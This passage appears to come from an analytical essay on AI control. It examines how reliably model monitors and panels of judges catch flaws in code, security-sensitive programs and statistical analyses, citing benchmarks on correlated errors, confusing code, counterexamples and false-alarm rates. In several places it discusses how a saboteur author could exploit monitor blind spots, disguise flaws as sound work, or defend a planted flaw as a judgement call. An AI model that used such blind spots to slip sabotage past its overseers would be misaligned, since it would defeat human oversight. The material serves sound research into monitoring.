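where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two prompts. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.206, it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate, but its errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.4.

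Combining weak and strong models gave more independent evidence. The average correlation between a frontier judge's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.8 independent judges. But the panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges (91.5% versus 93.3%). Developers that want only trusted monitors may also be unable to add frontier models.

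The average correlation can also hide a shared blind spot. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the data so that more of the wrong answers were ones a susceptible group of judges already favoured. The panel's majority verdicts became less reliable, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the panel's apparent size rose from 3.4 judges to 6. A developer looking only at those two figures would have concluded that the panel had improved.

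### Echo's comparison of three models

Results from the security firm Echo seem to conflict with this. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November 2026 Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source packages for vulnerabilities. Of the 121 distinct possible issues they flagged, 100 were each flagged by only one model, apparently 20 by two, and just one by all three. One might expect far more agreement if models think so much alike.

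Part of the explanation for the low overlap is that Echo ran each model only once. In one search of a large body of code, a model reports only some of the flaws it could recognise. If the three models had the same knowledge and each had a 17% chance of reporting any given issue in one run, then of 121 issues reported by at least one of them, about 99 would come from only one model, 20 from two and one from all three. That is almost exactly what Echo found. The low overlap therefore does not establish that the models know different things. Running each model several times would help to settle this, because a model that knew different things from the others would keep finding different issues.

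Some evidence suggests that models find different flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven findings that passed automated validation on one library, and GLM-5.3 found six validated issues on another that its rivals missed. *Beyond Fable*, from the security consultancy SRLabs, reports that each model it tested found different classes of vulnerability, and that even a much smaller model widened coverage as a second opinion. In Semgrep's test, when Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 examined whole files, each succeeded where the other failed. But many of Echo's 121 issues may not be real flaws. Echo tested only findings rated high or critical, and 42 of those 55 passed. The packages' maintainers had not confirmed the findings.

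Echo's count also leaves out every flaw that all three models missed. If the models disagreed on 121 flaws and another 30 depended on a fact none of them had, the comparison would produce the same figures with or without those 30. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had an answer key, so they could count the questions both models got wrong.

The studies of shared errors and Echo's comparison are compatible, because different monitors can find many different flaws and still all miss some of the same ones. To benefit from the monitors' differences, a developer has to act on a flag from any one of them and accept the additional false alarms. A majority vote would have discarded 100 of Echo's 121 issues. To discover what all the monitors miss, the developer needs flaws that somebody has identified without their help.

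## Language rules and rare inputs

The rules of a programming language determine what a program does, even where the code appears to mean something else. Suppose a programmer types three stock quantities as 100, 050 and 013, adding zeros so that they line up in a column. In C and Java, a leading zero means that the number is in base eight (octal), so the program treats 050 as 5 × 8 + 0 = 40 and 013 as 1 × 8 + 3 = 11, and reports 151 items in stock instead of 163. A monitor that lacks knowledge of this rule, or fails to apply it, will read the column as ordinary numbers and accept the program.

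### Patterns that readers misread

Atoms of confusion are small, valid code patterns that reliably mislead readers. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, took candidate patterns from notoriously confusing code, including winners of a contest for unreadable C programs. They asked 73 participants to work out by hand what short snippets would print. Each snippet with a candidate pattern had a plainer counterpart that did the same thing, so the researchers could separate the pattern's effect from the task's difficulty. Of the 19 candidates, 15 proved confusing. Some raised error rates by as much as 60%, according to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), by van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor. In a second experiment by Gopstein's team, 43 participants made more mistakes on longer programs that contained such patterns.

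Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the first experiment with 132 computer science students. On seven of the 14 patterns tested, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake than on the plainer version. One of the 14 patterns is the order of operations. The expression 2 − 4 / 2 equals 0 because division comes first, but someone working from left to right gets −1. The participants were novices, so experienced reviewers would probably do better.

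Atoms are too common for a monitor to flag every one, so it has to work out what each does in context. In *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) counted more than 3.6 million atoms in 14 large C and C++ projects, or about one in every 23 lines. At that rate, a sound program of 1,000 lines contains about 43, and a monitor that flagged them all would have a false-alarm rate close to 100%. Bug fixes were 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove an atom, so atoms have some connection with faults, but a weak one.

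In a later study, *Thinking aloud about confusing code* (2020), researchers watched 14 programmers work through such snippets. Some programmers had never seen the construct, some misunderstood it, and others knew it but weren't paying attention. Programmers also gave right answers without understanding the code and wrong answers despite understanding it. Testers should therefore use several cases to check whether a monitor knows a rule.

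### Whether models find the same code confusing

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, compared one language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with brain recordings of programmers. For the model they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is:

perplexity = (1 / P)^(1/n),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence and n is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. For the programmers they used an electrical signal that peaks about 600 milliseconds after the eye lands on something, and that also appears when a sentence has an unexpected but plausible ending.

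Perplexity rose at the atoms of confusion, and where it rose most, the programmers' signal tended to be strongest too. Perplexity measures how unexpected the code is to the model, not whether the model interprets it correctly. A model may have high perplexity at 013 and still interpret it correctly as 11, or low perplexity at a construct that it has always misinterpreted. The study therefore gives no catch rate. Its practical value for monitoring is probably in choosing which lines to check again. A developer could have the monitor re-examine the lines where its perplexity was highest, which might help it catch the kinds of flaws it can already recognise.

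### Explaining code and predicting what it does

The pilot study by van de Wetering and colleagues tested whether models get such code wrong. They took C++ code from three widely used libraries and prepared matching versions with and without each atom. They asked the default free versions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which ran GPT-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to explain 20 snippets per atom. They also asked these two and Gemini Flash 3.5 to predict the output of five snippets per atom.

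The explanations were correct for every atom except numbers in an unusual base, where accuracy fell to 90%. The models did worse at predicting the output of those snippets. ChatGPT got all five right in the plain version but only two with the atom, while Copilot dropped from five to four. The errors in both tasks came from reading octal numbers as decimal. ChatGPT also fell from four correct predictions to two on an intricate C++ idiom for choosing between versions of a function. Several patterns that often mislead people, including the order of operations, caused no drop.

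These samples are very small. If the atom made no difference, a gap at least as large as five against two, in either direction, would turn up about one time in six. With about ten patterns and three models, a few such gaps are likely by chance. I give the octal result more weight because the same misreading appeared in both tasks.

Van de Wetering and colleagues suggest that a model can explain code by recognising familiar patterns, without following its execution step by step. A monitor may therefore describe the purpose of every part of a program correctly and still have the wrong value for one line. For example, it could accurately say that the stock program "adds up the quantities and prints the total" while expecting the wrong total. Asking the monitor to predict the total is a better check, and running the program is better still, if somebody compares the result with the actual stock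 in the warehouse.

The models were also fairly reliable at rewriting snippets to remove the confusing patterns, so a developer could have a trusted model rewrite the code more plainly and then run both versions. Even a mistaken rewrite could be useful. If the model misread 013 and 050 as decimal numbers, its version would print 163 instead of the original's 151, and the difference would lead a reviewer to the line.

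### Operations that C leaves undefined

Running the code is less helpful when the language doesn't define what should happen. The C standard gives no meaning to certain operations, known as undefined behaviour, such as reading beyond the end of a list or adding two ordinary integers whose sum is too large to store. The program may give the right answer, give a wrong one or crash, and the outcome can change with the compiler (the software that translates the code for the machine) or its settings. The compiler may assume that such operations never occur, which helps it produce faster programs.

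A monitor can therefore reason carefully about what a line would do and still be wrong, because the language doesn't define the result. The monitor has to recognise that the operation is undefined. A program that passes all its tests today may fail after a routine compiler update, even though its code hasn't changed. Tools called sanitizers can detect many undefined operations while a program runs, but only on the inputs tested. A developer can also require a restricted language that rules out most undefined operations.

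The studies of atoms don't show how often monitors miss this kind of flaw. Langhout and Aniche note that the definition of an atom excludes undefined behaviour, because atoms are meant to isolate misunderstandings of code that has a definite meaning.

### Why tests miss rare inputs

A program can be right on almost every input because most inputs take the same few paths through it. Suppose a subscription program fails only for customers who joined on 29 February. That is one date in 1,461. If each test uses a random date, the chance that n tests include the bad one is

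1 − (1 − 1/1,461)^n,

which is about 13% for 200 tests and 50% for 1,000. If the failure also requires a payment plan that one customer in 50 has chosen, 1,000 random tests will find it only about 1.4% of the time. A tester who thinks of leap years and looks at the payment plans needs just one test.

Programmers often write the tests for their own code, and someone who forgot a case while writing the program is likely to forget it again while testing. Even specialists' test collections leave gaps. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined four such collections for programming-contest problems and found that they accepted 14% to 25% of the wrong programs. When the researchers added tests aimed at particular programs' weaknesses, that share fell to about 4%. They appear to have measured the improvement on the same programs the new tests were aimed at, so those tests would probably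 catch fewer faults in other programs.

Predicting what a program does on a given input is also a different task from finding an input that makes it do something else. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat et al., 2026) tested 13 models on both, using 445 pairs of tasks built from short Python programs. In one task, the model had to say which lines would run on a given input. In the other, it had to change the input so that the program took a branch it had not taken before. Models that were good at one task often failed to get both right, and larger models were not always better. A monitor that can trace the billing program correctly on an ordinary invoice may still be unable to work out which invoice would break it.

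### When the flaw is a missing check

A missing check is harder for a monitor to notice than a wrong line, because there is no faulty line to read. If the code doesn't check for a count of zero, for example, the monitor has to work out that it should. The monitor may also treat the case as already handled elsewhere in the program, which is sometimes correct.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how much harder omissions are to notice than other errors. They had a model explain moral judgements about everyday scenes, then altered some explanations by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Participants noticed 39% of the omissions, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, and wrongly reported errors in 15.5% of the unaltered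 explanations. Six models also caught fewer omissions (30% to 68%) than contradictions (70% to 94%).

Repeating the question helped little. When the researchers asked a model about the same explanations five times, it recognised omissions in 28.4% of the attempts. If the attempts had been independent, about 81% of the omissions would have been caught at least once, but only 42% were. The model missed the other 58% in all five attempts, the kind of persistent failure that makes a blind spot.

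But the models could recognise many of the missing steps when prompted to look for them, so missing knowledge was often not the cause. With a general question about errors, they detected 31% of omissions. When the prompt described the kinds of error to look for, they detected 79%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%. This resembles the hint test. Zhang's judges also improved when told to look for what an answer had left out.

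None of this involved code, and some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. The equivalent assumption in a program is easier to check, because a reviewer can look for the code that handles the case or run the program on it. The percentages may therefore not carry over to code, but I expect the direction of the effect to, since a reader of code also has to recall the missing item.

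### Finding an input that breaks the program

A counterexample is a permitted input on which a program gives a wrong result. It is valuable in a review because a human can run the program on that input and see it fail, without having to trust the monitor's judgement.

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) built REFUTE, a benchmark that tests whether models can produce counterexamples. It contains 324 wrong programs submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site. The researchers preferred subtle faults, especially in programs that had passed all the original tests before another contestant broke them, and removed programs that simple random tests could break. For each program, the model read the problem and the code, then wrote a script that produced an input. The researchers checked that the input was permitted and compared the program's output with that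 of a correct solution.

When REFUTE appeared in February 2025, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs in the main tests, even when they could run code. Yet o3-mini, the best of them, could solve an estimated 48% of the same problems from scratch, based on its contest rating.

The researchers also gave the models a correct solution, which amounts to a reference test. O3-mini's success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 5.8% to 4.6%. Evidently, knowing how to solve the problem didn't give the models the skill to work out where the two programs would behave differently.

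REFUTE is a stricter test than ordinary monitoring, because a monitor can rightly flag a program as suspicious without producing an input that breaks it. The models in REFUTE were also told that every program was wrong, so the benchmark doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. Its result is still evidence against assuming that a model able to write a correct program can find the fault in a wrong one.

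Nearly all of these faults were honest mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found 21 programs in which contestants had planted a rare failure on purpose, perhaps as bait for rivals who earn points by breaking other people's programs. They removed these programs and describe the planted parts as quite overt. They could only count planted faults that an expert recognised, so a better-disguised one would have stayed in the benchmark as an apparent mistake. The 21 cases therefore don't show that deliberate flaws are usually easy to see.

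If a monitor misses honest mistakes, that suggests it would miss similar sabotage too, because a monitor that can't see why a program breaks on a rare input isn't helped by the author knowing why. Catching honest mistakes is weaker evidence that it would catch sabotage, because a saboteur could concentrate on the flaws it still misses. A deliberate flaw may sometimes be easier to catch, for instance if it needs a line of code that has no other purpose, but a high score on honest mistakes doesn't show how often that happens.

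### How far the gap has closed

Results from 2026 are much better. CodeHacker gives a model tools for running code and several attempts to correct an invalid test. Shi and colleagues tried it on programs that had passed one set of tests but failed a stricter official set. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them, GPT-5-Mini 51.4% and the smaller Qwen3-32B 23.6%. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.8% and Qwen's to 10.0%.

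In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether a program is correct and to produce a counterexample if it isn't. They used two collections of programs. The hard part of UOJ-Bench has 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests but failed on an input that a member of the contest community later found. All of these are faulty, so Deng and colleagues included one correct program for every two faulty ones in their own collection, USACO-Judge. People wrote some of the USACO-Judge programs, and AI models wrote the others.

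They also trained a model called Arbiter, starting from the fairly small Qwen3.6-35B. At first they rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of its training programs were faulty, it learned to favour rejection and nearly stopped running tests. They then gave most of the reward for working counterexamples. The table gives results on the hard part of each collection.

| Model | Faulty UOJ-Bench programs broken | Faulty USACO-Judge programs broken | Correct verdicts on USACO-Judge |
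|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, without tools | 10.9% | 21.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, with tools | 31.5% | 45.9% | 65.3% |
| Arbiter, with tools | 50.7% | 79.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without tools | 67.1% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| Highest-scoring model overall, without tools | 77.0% | 92.0% | 90.8% |

For the strongest models, most of the gap seen in REFUTE seems to have closed. The two best models of early 2025 averaged about 4% on the REFUTE programs that had passed every initial test and were later broken. On programs of a similar kind in the hard part of UOJ-Bench, the best model reached 77%. The comparison is rough, because the problems come from different contests and neither 2026 study ran its models on REFUTE. Models still seem worse at finding faults than at writing correct code, though the difference is smaller than in REFUTE. On a benchmark built from wrongly accepted programs,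 Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 solved about 82% of the problems at the first attempt and broke 64.8% of the faulty programs, while GPT-5-Mini solved about 77% and broke 51.4%.

The gap is much wider for models a developer might use as trusted monitors. Qwen3.6-35B without tools broke only 11% of the hard UOJ-Bench programs. Its verdicts on USACO-Judge were right 64.6% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected every program. Tools roughly doubled or tripled the number of programs it broke but barely improved its verdicts. Training it to find counterexamples improved both, and one attempt by the trained model, Arbiter, broke more programs than eight attempts by the original model without tools.

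Arbiter still raises many false alarms. In one training run, its catch rate on the hard USACO-Judge programs was about 89% and its false-alarm rate was 23%, based on figures from Deng and colleagues. An extra penalty for accepting faulty programs raised the catch rate to about 93%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 37%. Human reviewers can deal with many of these flags quickly by asking for a counterexample. Among 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses that were checked, its counterexamples worked for 72% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong or empty ones. A flag without a working counterexample is weaker evidence of a fault, but a reviewer can't dismiss it, because more than a quarter of Arbiter's correct diagnoses also lacked one.

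Contest problems also make this work easier than it would be in a company, because the programs are short and the problem statement specifies exactly which inputs are allowed and what the output should be. In a company, a monitor that hasn't seen the billing contract could run the billing program on 2.5, get 2 and have no reason to object.

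## Security flaws that only a specialist recognises

A program can do everything its users ask and still have a serious security flaw. Suppose the company with the billing program lets customers view invoices on a website, where each invoice's number is part of its web address. The program looks up the number and shows the right invoice to everyone who follows a link. But it never checks that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it, so a customer who types in a different number can read another customer's invoice.

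Ordinary tests won't reveal the flaw, because nothing goes wrong until somebody uses the site in a way its designer didn't intend. The subscription program that fails only for customers who joined on 29 February is hard to catch for a similar reason. But customers trigger the leap-year fault by chance, whereas an intruder searches for the harmful input and can use it repeatedly, so the rarity of that input offers little protection.

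To recognise such a flaw, a reviewer has to work out what an outsider can control, what they could gain, and whether another part of the program already stops them. Security specialists call this a threat model. A monitor without one may accept the program just because it shows the requested invoice.

### How well human reviewers do

Even experienced programmers often miss security flaws, partly because they aren't looking for them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of whom worked in software, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code had an SQL injection flaw. It inserted user input directly into a database command, so a hostile user could change what the command did. The other 66 reviewed a version that let employees buy extra days of holiday but accepted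 negative numbers, so an employee could receive money instead of paying it.

Before anyone had mentioned security, 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the injection flaw, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. After that, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did.

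Both flaws arise because the program accepts what the user enters without checking it, and spotting the negative number hardly requires specialist knowledge. But SQL injection is a textbook example that many participants recognised at once, whereas they had to imagine why someone would buy minus five days of holiday. Participants who never found the negative number blamed inattention or a focus on other things more often than a lack of knowledge. Eight had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

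The next experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), varied the reviewers' instructions. Its 150 participants reviewed code for registering users on a website, which contained two flaws. The program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when the database failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break quickly.

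| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen to suit the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security flaws made a large difference, but adding a checklist brought no statistically significant further improvement, even though both checklists had items that covered the two flaws. Most reviewers who had looked for security flaws and still missed the weak algorithm said that they lacked knowledge or experience, which may explain this result. Asking whether the program uses a safe algorithm doesn't help a reviewer who believes that MD5 is safe.

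Neither experiment included sound code, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers who flagged more. An earlier study gives some reason to suspect this. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

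### Old flaws in heavily reviewed code

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine over the network.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search, in which each run gave the model a program's source code, a closed environment to run it in, and a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. Different runs concentrated on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost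 under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. It began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested software projects, and researchers routinely feed it millions of randomly generated files to try to crash it. Triggering the flaw required a video unlike any that people normally make, and neither the random files nor human reviewers had exposed it. Anthropic did not rate it as critical. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found other vulnerabilities.

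These flaws were apparently honest mistakes. But an author with Mythos Preview's knowledge could recognise such flaws in its own work, while a weaker monitor might miss them, as OpenBSD's reviewers did.

Models earlier than Mythos Preview could already find many security flaws. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to report 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all genuine. In a test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused crashes of the mildest grade in 150 to 175 cases and of the next grade in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at those two grades and a few that were more serious. Its lead was much larger in turning flaws into working attacks, but a monitor doesn't need that ability to flag a flaw.

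Outsiders have confirmed only a small part of what Anthropic says it found. It claims to have found thousands more high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Security professionals it hired had checked 198 reports. Their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and was within one level in 98%. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. The OpenBSD flaw was among those patched, and FFmpeg's maintainers had fixed three of the vulnerabilities in their next release.

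Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe involve programs that read or write memory they shouldn't. A standard tool can confirm such errors while the program runs, which is why the researchers report no false alarms for FFmpeg. The tool wouldn't help with the invoice website, because showing a customer the wrong person's invoice causes no error that a computer could detect.

### Handing weaker models the right function

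A weaker model might miss these flaws because it lacks the knowledge to recognise them or because it doesn't look in the right place. Two security companies soon gave models the faulty function by itself, which amounts to a hint about where to look. Both companies sell tools for finding vulnerabilities, so they had an interest in the outcome.

In AISLE's test, all eight models caught the FreeBSD flaw, even one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, says a reader then pointed out that one of these models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired function. Fort gave seven models both versions of the function, in most cases three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 20 runs, but also flagged the repaired one in 13 of 19 runs.

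Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right every time. The others also caught every flawed version, but that is little evidence of what they knew, since most of them would probably have flagged the function anyway. Their most common objection to the repaired version was that a certain length might be negative and so pass the new check. FreeBSD stores that length in a type that can't be negative, and even if it could, the rules of C would have made the check reject it. The false alarms therefore came partly from mistakes about the kind of language rule that a monitor may not know.

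The models differed more clearly on the OpenBSD flaw. It combines a missing check with an arithmetic overflow, in which a number becomes too large to store and wraps round to a wrong value. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw and Kimi K2 most of it, but Qwen3 32B called the code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound, which gives away part of the answer.

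Semgrep left out such hints and compared attempts given the whole file with attempts given only the function. The table shows how many of eight attempts reported the flaw, at least in part, as the main finding.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
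| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

For the FreeBSD flaw, the main difficulty was evidently knowing where to look. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its eight attempts at the whole file, but only after naming a different flaw. Most of the successes on the OpenBSD flaw were only partial. Opus 4.6 noticed the missing check every time but explained the overflow only once, and GPT-5.4 never explained it. Without the overflow, the missing check seems harmless, so a monitor that noticed only the missing check could reasonably accept the code.

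These models surely know that numbers overflow, so they probably failed to apply that fact to the code. Gemini's eight misses could reflect a deeper gap, and a reference test would help show whether they do. Semgrep's prompt also asked the models to find "the vulnerability", which implies that there is one. Semgrep did not test the models on the repaired functions, so it reports catch rates but no false-alarm rate.

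A developer who doesn't know where to look can have a cheap model read all the code. AISLE's *System Over Model* claims that a simple system of this kind found new FreeBSD flaws that maintainers confirmed. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* tried the same software with two small open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both seemed to miss the known flaw at first. It turned up in a repeat run, but among so many false alarms that a person could easily have overlooked it.

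### Catch rates and false alarms

Larger benchmarks confirm that false alarms are a general problem. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models on vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its repaired version. Each model saw one function at a time and judged it three times, and the majority verdict counted as its answer. The rates below are calculated from their results on 1,000 pairs.

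| Model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 21.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3% | 71.7% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 55.5% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.6% | 73.0% | 2.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest catch rate in the table, but it flagged nearly everything. A monitor that flagged functions at random would have equal catch and false-alarm rates, so the difference between the two rates better shows what a model can recognise. For 37 of the 68 models, that difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single ordinary graphics card, did about as well as GPT-5.2.

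Small models may still know less about security than large ones. The models usually gave the same verdict on the flawed and repaired versions of a function, which may differ by only a few lines. Some functions are dangerous only because of how the rest of the program uses them, which no model could tell from the function alone. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since only half of the pairs come from flaws that someone had reproduced by running the code.

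The models may also have more relevant information than their verdicts reveal. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models and tested whether it could pick the vulnerable function in each pair. When both functions had the same length, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only the words in the code. The models' written verdicts ranked the pairs correctly only 50% to 57% of the time. But the classifier's signal tended to follow the code that a repair adds, so it may have learned to recognise repairs more than unsafe code.

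*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better figures on 150 functions in C, Java and Python. Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 43% of the sound ones. The six general-purpose models had false-alarm rates of 15% to 46%. The researchers' own specialised model caught about 85% of the vulnerable functions and flagged under 10% of the sound ones. The evidence so far comes from the company that made the model, but if independent testers can reproduce it, a smaller model with the right training could be a better security monitor than a stronger general one.

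Human reviewers could not keep up at such rates. In the earlier example, an author submits 1,000 sound pieces of work and 20 flawed ones. A monitor with Opus 4.8's rates would flag about 14 of the flawed pieces and 550 of the sound ones, so only one flag in 40 would be justified. The real proportion should be better, because sound work in a company will rarely resemble a known vulnerability as closely as the repaired functions do. But an author who wanted to hide a flaw could make the flawed work resemble sound work.

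Reading a whole project instead of one function removes only some of these difficulties. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared specialised detectors, general-purpose AI agents and traditional analysis tools. The general-purpose agents had the highest catch rate on a controlled benchmark. An experiment that gave guidance on library functions confirmed that not fully knowing what those functions do was a major cause of misses. Prominent causes of false alarms included losing track of data as it passes between functions and misunderstanding what the code means.

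### Limits that the code doesn't state

Models now seem to avoid the best-known security flaws when they write programs. In July 2026 the security company Theori examined 28 applications that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built. Theori expected to find SQL injection and similar textbook flaws everywhere but found hardly any, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. Andrew Wesie, Theori's technology chief, explains that models understand well-documented flaws better, and that such flaws need less context to recognise and fix.

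The most common problem, at 21% of the findings, was code that lets a user exhaust the system's resources. A program might return a million records in response to one request, or accept any number of requests per second. Recognising this requires knowing the system's limits, for example "how many requests per second is it expected to handle", as Wesie puts it. That number is often missing from the code and, unlike the rounding rule in the billing contract, may not be in any other document either. In that case, somebody has to decide on the limit and write it down before a developer can give it to the monitor.

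A monitor that doesn't know the right number could still catch the worst cases by checking whether there is any limit at all. If a program has no maximum page size, a person who knows the system can decide whether it needs one. A limit that is far too high is harder to catch, because a monitor that doesn't know whether the server can handle 50 or 5,000 requests per second has no basis for flagging either figure.

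Theori also found that flaws like the one in the invoice website became more common as programs grew. They made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in a large one that a model had rewritten from an older program. A model can easily check who owns an invoice in one place, but when it has to apply the same rule in hundreds of places, it misses a few. A monitor mostly needs to be thorough to catch these gaps, and a conventional program that lists every place without an ownership check may be more reliable than another reading by the same model.

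These results describe the flaws that models introduce when they write code, so they don't measure how often a monitor would catch those flaws. Theori's own scans began with 8,827 detections. After removing duplicates and trying to demonstrate each remaining flaw, Theori had 434 confirmed flaws. That 5% indicates how much checking a security team has to do before it can act on an automated reviewer's reports. It doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, because many of the other detections were duplicates and some may have been real flaws that Theori failed to demonstrate.

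## Specialist knowledge outside programming

A reviewer who suspects a fault in a program can usually run it. A reviewer who doubts a drug dose, a statistical analysis or the plan of a laboratory experiment often has nothing to run, because the real test would be to treat the patients or repeat the experiment. Mathematics is a partial exception, since a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

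The knowledge may also be scarce. Any programmer can look up how Python rounds, but very few people can judge the constants in a cryptographic standard.

Many specialist decisions also have no single right answer. A chemist who weighs a product before it is fully dry counts leftover solvent as product and reports a yield that is too high. But chemists decide case by case how long to dry a product, so a reader who sees "dried for one hour" can't tell a mistake from a reasonable choice. If a monitor questioned the drying time, a saboteur could defend it as a matter of judgement.

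### Two hundred teeth

Suppose a study compares a new toothpaste with an old one. Ten people use each, and a dentist scores the plaque on ten teeth per person, giving 200 scores. The researchers apply a t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and get a p-value of 0.006. If the toothpastes worked equally well, a difference at least this large would turn up about six times in a thousand.

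The t-test assumes that the scores are independent of each other. But teeth in the same mouth share the same diet and the same brushing, so their scores tend to be alike. If m is the number of teeth scored per person and ρ is the correlation between two teeth in the same mouth, the 200 scores carry only as much information as

200 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain and colleagues used the same discount for judges whose errors overlap. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the study has the equivalent of about 36 independent scores. The uncertainty is about 2.3 times what the test assumed, and the p-value rises to about 0.25, which is hardly any evidence that the new toothpaste works better.

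A reader without statistical training sees a respected test, a fairly large sample and a small p-value (0.006). The arithmetic is right, so rerunning the analysis gives the same result. The phrase "ten teeth per person" reveals the flaw, but it looks like thoroughness to this reader.

To judge how much the mistake matters, a monitor needs to know both that the scores are assumed to be independent and, from dentistry, how strongly scores from the same mouth are correlated. If that correlation, ρ, were only 0.02, the 200 scores would carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the mistake would hardly matter. An author whose statistical mistake was caught could therefore still claim that teeth in one mouth differ more than the monitor thinks.

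AI reviewers of real statistical work also seem better at checking calculations than at interpreting them. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent review 72 graduate statistics projects. They compared the agents' reviews with instructor-checked reviews by other students. The agents found serious bugs that the human reviewers had missed. In one project, the code used the number of people currently infected where it needed the number of new infections.

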